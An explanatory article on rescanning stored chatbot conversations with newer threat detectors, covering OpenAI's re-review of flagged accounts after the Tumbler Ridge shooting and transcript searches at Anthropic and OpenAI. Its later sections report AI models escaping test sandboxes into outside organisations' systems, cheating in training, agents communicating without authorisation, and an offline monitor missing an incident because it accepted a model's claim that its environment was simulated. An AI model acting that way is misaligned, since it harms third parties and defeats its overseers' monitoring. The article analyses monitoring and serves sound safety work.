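# Rescanning stored chatbot conversations with new threat detectors

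## What a rescan is and how it differs from other checks

Companies that run chatbots store many of the conversations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also run automatic tests on conversations to find signs of danger, such as a planned attack or an attempt to build a weapon, and both keep changing the tests. A *detector* is any automatic test for dangerous content, whether it is a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), a list of known illegal files, or a language model told what to look for. A *rescan* means running a detector over stored conversations that are older than the detector.

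In an invented case, a man asks a chatbot in March about the fair his town holds every October. He asks which evening draws the biggest crowd, which gates the organisers lock after dark, and how long an ambulance needs to reach the field. He says he is writing a short story. He also pastes a link to a page on an online forum and asks for a summary. The company's detector scores each message separately on a scale from 0 to 1. No message scores above 0.31, and the company looks closer only at 0.80 or above, so no one reads the conversation. In September the company builds a detector that assesses conversations as a whole, then runs it on its stored chats. This conversation scores 0.86, and a reviewer opens it four weeks before the fair. The man may be planning an attack, or he may only have been writing a story.

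### How a chat safety system works

The conversation goes into a log, and a detector scans it, either while the user is typing or later, and usually gives it a score. OpenAI offers outside developers a free detector that, according to its guide, returns a yes-or-no mark and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as threatening harassment or instructions for self-harm. The company running the chatbot sets a *threshold*, the score or degree of risk above which it acts. A conversation above the threshold gets a *flag*, a mark for closer review. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

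OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automatic system can detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. The reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the account (the user may appeal) or pass the case on for a deeper investigation against structured criteria. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Such a report, made on the company's own initiative, is a *referral*. Cases can also arise without a detector, since OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists reports from users and outsiders alongside the automatic tools.

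"Threshold" therefore has two meanings here. One is the score needed before a person looks at a case. The other is the judgement about risk that a person makes when deciding whether to tell the police. The man in March scored below the first threshold, so nobody made that judgement about him.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose a company runs a detector over 1,000 chats, of which 10 are truly dangerous. These figures are invented too.

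| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous chats | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless chats | 32 | 958 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of dangerous conversations that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The other 32 flagged conversations are harmless and are called *false positives*. If the company raises the threshold, it might get 12 flags, 6 of them correct. Precision would rise to 50%, but recall would fall to 60%, and two more dangerous conversations would go unread. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a better detector can reduce both.

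The table is optimistic because it assumes that one chat in a hundred is dangerous, which is a high rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It concludes that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

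Detectors also work better on some kinds of harm than on others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) scores the company's public detector on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.637 on threatening harassment. A company that announces a new detector may have improved detection of one kind of harm and hardly improved detection of another.

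### Five checks that are not rescans

*Live monitoring* happens while the user waits. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, filters prompts and answers in real time at set thresholds. Classifiers that run afterwards can outperform live ones because they have looser limits on time and computing power, according to a 2025 Anthropic report on its safeguards. The March conversation passed live monitoring, but a slower detector might have flagged it the same night.

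If the detector already existed in March, that slower check would be *delayed monitoring*, in which the text is stored before it is checked but the detector is at least as old as the text. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' storage for its most capable models, even for most business customers that had *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which a company keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. One technique sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each variation may look insignificant on its own. Delayed monitoring is mostly unavailable where a company stores nothing. The systems that OpenAI already had for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction individually, according to OpenAI's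 *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and afterwards there is no text left to rescan.

A *re-review* applies a new rule to cases that an earlier detector had already flagged. Canada asked OpenAI for this after the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that OpenAI had found and banned the shooter's account eight months earlier without telling the police. The man's conversation about the fair was not flagged, so a re-review would not reach it, however strict the new rule.

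After a shooting at Florida State University in 2025, OpenAI identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and passed the information to the police, a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This kind of check, a *look-up*, starts from a name, so it needs no detector or threshold, and it usually comes too late to prevent anything. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account the same way, after the police had named her, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

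*Preservation for a court* involves only storing conversations, and nobody tests them for danger as part of the order. In a copyright suit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep user data, and The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* notes that the order covered even deleted conversations. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) records that the duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but that the newspaper continued to demand a set of data from April to September of that year. Such orders leave more old text in existence, which is one reason people confuse preservation with scanning.

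Unlike all five, a rescan uses a detector newer than the conversations it checks, and it covers conversations whether or not anyone had doubts about them before. In 2026, Anthropic rescanned 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training. Live checks can also run alongside searches of stored conversations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test environment and, separately, automated monitors that search stored transcripts for earlier escapes. The security firm Netskope sells employers a "retroactive scan" of their staff's stored ChatGPT conversations, and its *Next-Gen ChatGPT Enterprise Inventory Scanning (Retroactive Scan)* uses exposed payment-card data as the worked example.

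### Why an old conversation can look different today

The words the man typed in March are the same in September, so at least one of four other things has to change before a rescan flags them.

The newer detector may be better. In the invented case, the March detector read single messages, while the September one reads the whole exchange. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that in real chats, too, a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else beside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. After OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use such context, safe responses in difficult long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm but by only 16% for harm to others. Those figures measure the chatbot's replies, not a detector's recall, but they suggest that danger to other people is harder to recognize from context.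 A newer detector isn't always better, though. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a developer posting as adharbertwork reported that switching to OpenAI's newer public model raised daily flags from about 10 to about 1,000, on traffic of a few thousand items. One developer's complaint proves little about the model in general, but it shows how a rescan could produce many new flags only because the software changed.

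A list of known threats may have a new entry. For images, companies use *hash matching*, in which software computes a short code from a file and compares it with a list of codes of known illegal files. In October 2025 OpenAI described using blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images. If investigators add a file to the list in August, a copy that someone uploaded in March becomes detectable only in August. The forum link in the man's conversation could work the same way if the page later appeared on a list of sites that recruit for violence. Although the matching software is old, the list is part of the detector, so no detector for that page existed in March.

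People may also have learned something about the world. Suppose that in June someone attacks a fair in another country, and investigators find that the attacker had timed the ambulances. The man's third question would then look different to both detectors and people. New knowledge can also come from medicine. OpenAI consulted mental health experts for its 2025 work and afterwards added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models, so there is now a category for exchanges that nobody would have counted as a warning sign in 2023.

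Or the company may have changed its rule. eWEEK reports that after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said it would adjust its thresholds so that it would now refer a similar case to the police. If the company in the example decides in August to review questions about crowds and emergency services even when the user states no intent, and builds a detector for them, the rescan will flag the man.

Whether a September flag came from a better detector or a changed rule affects how to judge what the company did in March. If the detector improved, the company could not have raised the flag in March with the tools it had. But if only the rule changed, it may have had everything it needed and not raised the flag because its rules at the time didn't call for one.

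### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the company kept the March score of 0.31 and in September lowers its threshold from 0.80 to 0.30. The conversation is now flagged. This is not a rescan, because no detector has run on the conversation since March, and it is not a re-review, because there was no earlier flag. The effect on the man is still the same, since a stranger reads his March conversation in September. Any limits that a company places on rescans should therefore also cover lowered thresholds, or staff could reach the same conversations by lowering the threshold instead. Stored scores can also become outdated when the detector's model changes. OpenAI warns developers that it will keep upgrading the model behind its public detector, and that rules built on the scores "may need recalibration". A score of 0.31 from the March model may not mean the same thing as 0.31 from its successor.

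A scan is a rescan if the detector is newer than the chats, even if the scan names nobody. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and applied them to 1.5 million Claude chats. They also went back through conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They reported rates and summaries of clusters. Severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and moderate or severe cases seemed to grow more common in the feedback data over the year. In such a scan, the man's chat would add one to a count, and no reviewer would open it. Most objections to rescanning are much weaker in this case, but there is also much less hope of stopping him.

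Detector upgrades make rescans harder to distinguish from delayed monitoring. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a "rolling window" of recent traffic, which business customers can store in their own cloud accounts. When Anthropic installs a better detector, every conversation already in the window is older than the detector, so the next pass over those conversations is strictly a rescan. The distinction matters little when the window covers a few weeks, but a great deal when an archive covers several years. A new instruction has the same effect as an upgrade. A language model in use since January becomes a new detector when staff tell it in September to look for something else.

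Two other designs fall outside the definition. ChatGPT's "safety summaries" are short notes about earlier warning signs, kept for a limited time, which the chatbot can use when it answers a later conversation. This is live monitoring that draws on earlier chats, unless the company has a new model write fresh notes from old chats. OpenAI's planned Private Safety Processing would look for patterns across related interactions of customers with zero data retention and, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes it, send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. That signal is not enough for a rescan, because a detector built in September needs the text of the conversations from March.

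### The case for and the case against

Without rescanning, a company judges each conversation with whatever detector it had that month and never corrects the mistakes. Some of the people it missed are still planning. The man's fair has not taken place yet, so a flag in September could still matter. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction once and discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. Its *Previous goals*, a page of retired safety commitments, states that zero data retention for every customer "would greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. Both statements defend storing conversations but do not mention rescanning them. But if a company already holds the text for safety reasons, it is hard to see why it should test that text only with its older tools. Rescanning also lets the company measure what its earlier detectors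 missed, which it could hardly do another way.

The size of the archive is an argument against rescanning. A detector with the precision in the table above produces four false alarms for every true one, and the ratio is far worse for rarer dangers, so reviewers would read the private conversations of many people who did nothing. Those people wrote under the rules and tools of the time. Old text is also poor evidence about a person today, because the short story may be finished or the crisis over. Mistakes can send police to someone's home. Futurism, writing about OpenAI's referral policy in 2025, raised the case of a prankster who poses as someone else and types threats to get that person raided. Such a trick would be harder to untangle if the conversation were months old. Rescanning could also damage trust. When the court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, its chief operating officer,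 Brad Lightcap, called the order an overreach that could undermine users' trust, and a company that searches its archive again with every new detector invites the same complaint. The case for a rescan depends on whether it would find enough people like the man, early enough, to justify opening the conversations of all the others who were only writing a story.

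## OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge and the re-review of flagged accounts

The most prominent demand of 2026 for a second look at old conversations arose from a ChatGPT account that OpenAI's automated system had already flagged in June 2025. The account belonged to the person who would later carry out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, in a letter that staff had reviewed whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its rules but did not refer it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the messages included references to gun violence.

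On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

OpenAI already had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her second account, which the company found only after the police named her. OpenAI gave the account to the police, as O'Leary's letter records, but by then it could only help them reconstruct what had happened.

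### The letter of 26 February and the new referral test

Canadian ministers called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed with the meeting. O'Leary's letter came two days later. Its central claim is that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police "if it were discovered today", because the company had relaxed its criteria some months earlier with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts.

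OpenAI has not published the full older criteria. The closest public wording is in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, two months after the ban. Under that policy, the company "may refer" a case if reviewers find an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The newer criteria allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack but may still pose a "potential risk of imminent violence". The table compares the two versions and shows how each applies to the invented man who asked a chatbot about his town's October fair.

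| Element | Older test | Newer test | The man who asked about the fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Apparently expected | May be missing | A named event |
| Means | Apparently expected | May be missing | No weapon mentioned |
| Timing | Apparently expected | May be missing | The busiest evening in October |
| Imminence | Needed: imminent planning or threat | Still needed: imminent risk | Seven months off in March, four weeks off in September |

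The word "apparently" is needed because O'Leary's letter only implies that a missing detail used to count against a referral. Staff may have required all three details or merely weighed them. OpenAI also seems to test for risk now instead of planning, and risk is easier to establish when a user talks about violence without laying out a plan. The 2025 policy said that OpenAI "may" refer a case, but its April 2026 post on community safety says "we notify law enforcement".

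OpenAI says its current test would catch this account, but it is not obvious how, because the test still requires imminent risk and the attack came eight months after the ban. Reviewers may now treat violence as imminent whenever it could happen at any time, or the June conversations may have looked more urgent than the date of the attack suggests. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said in a statement quoted by MobileSyrup that people make the toughest calls "within standards to minimize discretion". Outsiders can't tell how much discretion is left without seeing those standards.

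The new rules are also voluntary, and OpenAI can reverse them at any time (The Next Web, 2026). David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting because he thinks companies shouldn't set their own. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory reporting standards could harm privacy, and compared them to having Google monitor and report on people's emails. The media commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison, arguing that chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive.

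O'Leary wrote only that the work with experts began "several months ago", and OpenAI did not give a date for the rule change when a broadcaster asked, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria were in force by November 2025, for example, OpenAI had about three months when it could have gone back through its recent bans for violence and found this account, but it had almost no time if they took effect in early February. The strongest argument for routinely re-reviewing cases whenever a company relaxes its referral rule is that the ones that just missed the old standard are already on file, and staff have already read them.

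### What Solomon asked for

Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by video on 4 March. According to the minister's statement, which CKOM carried in a Canadian Press story, Altman agreed that OpenAI would apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged, then report to the RCMP, Canada's national police, any that now qualified but that it had not referred at the time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) gives the period as the past year, which would include the June 2025 ban.

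Solomon's request covered only what had been flagged since about March 2025, not everyone's chats. Its size is unclear because "flagged" could mean every message that an automatic system had marked, which might be an enormous number at a company with more than a billion users, or only the cases that reached a human reviewer. The promise to report to the RCMP suggests that the review was about users in Canada, but the published reports don't confirm this.

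It is also uncertain whether OpenAI accepted the request in the form Solomon described. A spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed stronger referral criteria and better use of local context, but did not specifically confirm that the company would apply the new standards retroactively. OpenAI declined to comment to Osman on the request, although Solomon said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way. The letter of 26 February contains no promise to reopen old cases. Its closest commitment is to periodically assess the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use, which could affect only future flags.

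Nine months later, neither OpenAI nor the Canadian government appears to have said how many accounts the company re-reviewed, how many it then referred to the RCMP, or whether it finished. Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to examine OpenAI's safety protocols, and CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* reported in spring 2026 that the work had begun. But reviewing protocols is different from counting missed cases. A count would be valuable well beyond Canada because it would show how many people meet a looser referral rule but not a strict one. If OpenAI had reopened several hundred cases and found two that now qualified, the new rule would look like a modest correction. If it had found eighty, that would suggest the old rule had excluded much of what the company now considers dangerous.

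### Lawsuits, referral figures and a promised report

Altman apologised to the town in an April letter, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The parents of a critically wounded girl had already sued in British Columbia in March (Fortune, 2026). Seven victims' families sued in April, and thirty more complaints followed in a San Francisco federal court on 2 September.

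British Columbia filed its own suit in the same court on 21 September. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. The province also calls the protections that OpenAI advertised "inadequate and unenforced". No court has tested these allegations. A few days before the province sued, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that British Columbia was the proper place to try them. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, answered that OpenAI had decided in California not to report.

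A subheading in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes the promised reforms as "never delivered" and presents this as something the lawsuit revealed. The article itself attributes a weaker claim to Sharma, that OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps to address the concerns of survivors, families and the community. OpenAI had by then published looser referral criteria and set up a direct contact with the RCMP, so "never delivered" is too strong for the reforms as a whole. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI carried out the re-review. The province is seeking damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could make some of OpenAI's voluntary measures binding.

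The province also asked for the shooter's conversations, and OpenAI refused. British Columbia's privacy commissioner first requested information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. The company then asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press (2026), in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*. In early December, Global News ran the headline *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If the logs become public, outsiders could compare the conversations with both versions of the referral test.

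OpenAI released its first substantial figure on referrals on 30 October 2026, reporting more than 200 to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no count of arrests and no earlier quarter for comparison. The total works out at roughly one referral for every five million users, based on the billion or so that Kwon mentioned in September. Without an earlier figure, it can't show whether the looser criteria increased referrals, and it doesn't separate new cases from old ones that a re-review had reopened.

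One of the two cases that OpenAI cited as evidence that its referrals disrupt violence seems to fall outside that quarter. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June and the referral came earlier. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

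OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. If the company carried out its re-review in the spring, as Solomon's account suggests, the results predate that period and OpenAI could leave them out without breaking its promise. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country. Since July, though, it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

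### Why a new detector would not have cured this failure

If OpenAI had built a much better detector in the autumn of 2025, kept its referral rule and rescanned every stored conversation, the detector would have flagged the June account again. Reviewers would have read the same messages, looked for credible and imminent planning, and presumably found none again. By OpenAI's own account, the original detector had worked, and the company later changed the rule. Re-reviewing flagged accounts under the new rule could have changed the outcome for this one, and it would not have required anyone to open the conversations of users no detector had flagged.

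The plaintiffs tell a different story about June 2025, in which the rule was not the main problem either. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people", and that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Kwon told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns play any part in such cases. If the plaintiffs are right, staff had wanted to call the police even under the old criteria, and a re-review would help only if the people with the final say decided differently the second time. Solomon's request left that final say with OpenAI, and the public record mentions no outside check on the individual decisions. (Whether anyone could have foreseen the shooting is a separate dispute.)

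OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting, so at least the detector meant to recognise returning users did fail. Nobody outside the company knows whether its other systems ever flagged the account's conversations. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who has read large parts of both accounts, asked OpenAI and got no answer. If they were flagged, a re-review could have reached this account too; otherwise, only a better detector could have found it before February.

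## What a rescan finds, what it misses and how many alarms are false

The public record on Tumbler Ridge contains no results from a rescan, but Anthropic published results from several rescans in 2026. The largest covered its own models' behaviour in tests, where the company could read any record and knew roughly what it was looking for. Private chats are harder to rescan, but some of the problems appeared even under these good conditions.

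### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its *transcripts*, the stored records of what a model wrote and did during a test, to find out whether Claude had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 runs of security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

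The search took a day to find three incidents in which a Claude model had reached real systems belonging to an outside organisation. The incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,501, because four runs had reached the same organisation. The earliest dated from April, so the harm had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had known about any of the incidents, and the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

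### The batch that nobody scanned

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its July search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. It scanned the batch and found one more incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an outside organisation's systems in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the miss to the company's use of an "agentic search", roughly one in which an AI agent decides where to look, which it had chosen so that it could disclose quickly.

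The July detector never ran on the transcript of the January incident, so there is no evidence that it would have failed to recognise it. A rescan's overall recall is the share of dangerous conversations that were scanned, multiplied by the detector's recall on those conversations. If a company scans three quarters of the dangerous conversations and its detector finds 90% of those, overall recall is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 75%. Anthropic's July search found three of the four incidents now known, which is also 75%, and a better detector would not have found the fourth.

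Outsiders can't easily judge a search's coverage from the total number of runs. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not. A list of what the search left out would have been more useful to Casar than the number of runs it included.

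### 481 million transcripts in two stages

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to security, and records from training. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. The four incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed and one in 69 million of the whole collection.

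The first pass presumably made the search affordable, since a simple program that looks for web addresses costs much less to run than a language model. But if a model had reached an outside system and the transcript showed no sign that the first pass recognised, Claude never saw that transcript. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 9.2 million Claude marked as suspicious or how many a person then read, so the precision of the second stage is unknown.

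Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A detector that misses half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The evidence is even weaker because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases, and it doesn't cover an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

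The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run such a search, but points out that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. Little of that delay came from the size of the archive, since Anthropic didn't start looking until late July and found the first three incidents a day later.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The closest substitute is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's August risk report and called their review relatively lightweight.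 After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also searched its own past tests and reported in a security update (METR, 2026) that it had found no evidence of any model hacking third parties. However, it described this as an initial scan, and Anthropic's initial scan had missed an incident.

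### Why a newer monitor would have missed the worst case

Anthropic also ran newer detectors over transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have caught them. One was an *offline monitor*, which reads transcripts after the event. It used Claude Opus 4.8 with instructions about what to look for, followed by a second filter. Another was the classifier that blocks risky actions when Claude Code, the company's programming tool, works on its own. The others were the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks.

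| Detector | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the incident |
| Claude Code classifier | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Cyberattack classifiers | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% | Flag over 40% |

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 incident the most worrying of the four, and the offline monitor would probably have missed it. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%.

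Hiding the reasoning could also make the monitor miss incidents. The monitor flagged the research model's incident, but probably would have missed it if that model had not written about the harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on a flag from either run, but that would add false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless transcripts the monitor flags when the reasoning is hidden.

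The cyberattack classifiers would be nearly useless for this search, even though they look like the best detectors in the table. They react within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of words), before the model has done anything wrong, probably because the instructions describe an attack exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests because they flag so much. A detector that flags nearly every security test will catch the seven runs that reached real systems, but it can't distinguish them from the others.

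Users also make excuses in their chats. The invented man who asked about his town's fair said he was writing a short story. If a detector treats that explanation as true, it won't flag the conversation. Ignoring such explanations may get him flagged, but it will also flag a great many people who really are writing stories.

Even after a detector has found the right transcript, people can misread it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because the models had written that they thought everything was simulated. Anthropic had found the transcripts in a day, but it took about six weeks to reach a better reading of them. By September, after weeks of experiments, it had concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence against the idea that everything was simulated. It also conceded that it should not have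 made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's own statements.

### Tuning a detector on what the investigation found

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also used its latest monitors to review records of its models' reasoning, actions and outputs in training and testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, as did unauthorised communication between *agents*, which are copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves.

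A rescan of this kind looks for trends and causes instead of single dangerous cases. Anthropic did something similar when it searched training records for cases where a model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that nothing was real. It found such cases in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, concentrated in computer tasks, some of which could not be solved because they were faulty. The company has since fixed or removed many of those tasks. Occasional false positives do little damage to such a study as long as they don't outnumber the true cases and the detector's errors stay about the same over time.

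OpenAI writes that it improved its monitor's recall "using the hindsight of our investigation". This makes sense for finding more examples of a known problem, but judging the monitor on the same cases can make it look better than it is. Suppose investigators keep rewriting a detector's instructions until it flags all ten transcripts from one incident. Its recall on those ten is now 100%, but the instructions may be tuned to that incident's vocabulary. If the next group of models uses other words, the detector might find only four of ten cases from a new incident.

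The usual remedy is to set some known cases aside while tuning the detector, then test it on them. But if all ten transcripts come from the same incident, the ones set aside will resemble the rest, and the test will be too easy. Cases from another company or another year would make a fairer test. A company that tunes its detector on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations would likewise need to test it on conversations from people who planned different attacks and wrote about them differently.

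OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It doesn't say whether the current system includes the improvements it made with hindsight. If it does, the test is partly circular. OpenAI already had monitors for model reasoning before the incident, but they did not run on these tests, so its failure too was partly one of coverage. (The company had also missed or failed to act on earlier warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.)

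In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters makes the more basic objection that monitoring a model's reasoning offers little practical protection, because recognising bad behaviour in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. OpenAI's published result doesn't resolve this, because it covers activity already known to be bad and doesn't include a count of the harmless runs that the same monitor would have flagged. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule that can work only if false alerts are rare.

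For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI trying to form their own understanding of what the models had done. OpenAI chose their first set of transcripts by looking for signs of intrusion. That sample is useful for studying the attack, but it can't show how often the same signs appear in harmless runs.

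### A billion chats, a hundred of them dangerous

Küsters's objection is even more serious for users' chats, because almost all of them are harmless. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that a detector flags. In the earlier table of 1,000 chats, it was 32 out of 990, or 3.2%. At that rate, a billion harmless chats would produce 32 million false alarms.

Suppose a much better detector scans an archive of a billion chats, of which 100 are dangerous. (These figures are invented, but a company with more than a billion users could easily have an archive that large.) The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the dangerous chats and about a million harmless ones. Only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged chat, reading them all takes about 83,000 hours, or about 40 people working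 for a year.

So the company adds another detector, which runs only on the flagged chats. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 dangerous chats and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about one in 13 is dangerous. Reviewers can read them all in 90 hours. The added detector misses nine more dangerous chats, which brings the total missed to 19 out of 100.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

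| Change | Dangerous chats left | Harmless chats left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| First detector's recall is 99%, not 90% | 89 | 1,000 | 8.2% |
| First detector's false-positive rate is 0.01%, not 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The archive holds 10 dangerous chats, not 100 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Second detector keeps 10% of false alarms, not 0.1% | 81 | 100,000 | 0.08% |

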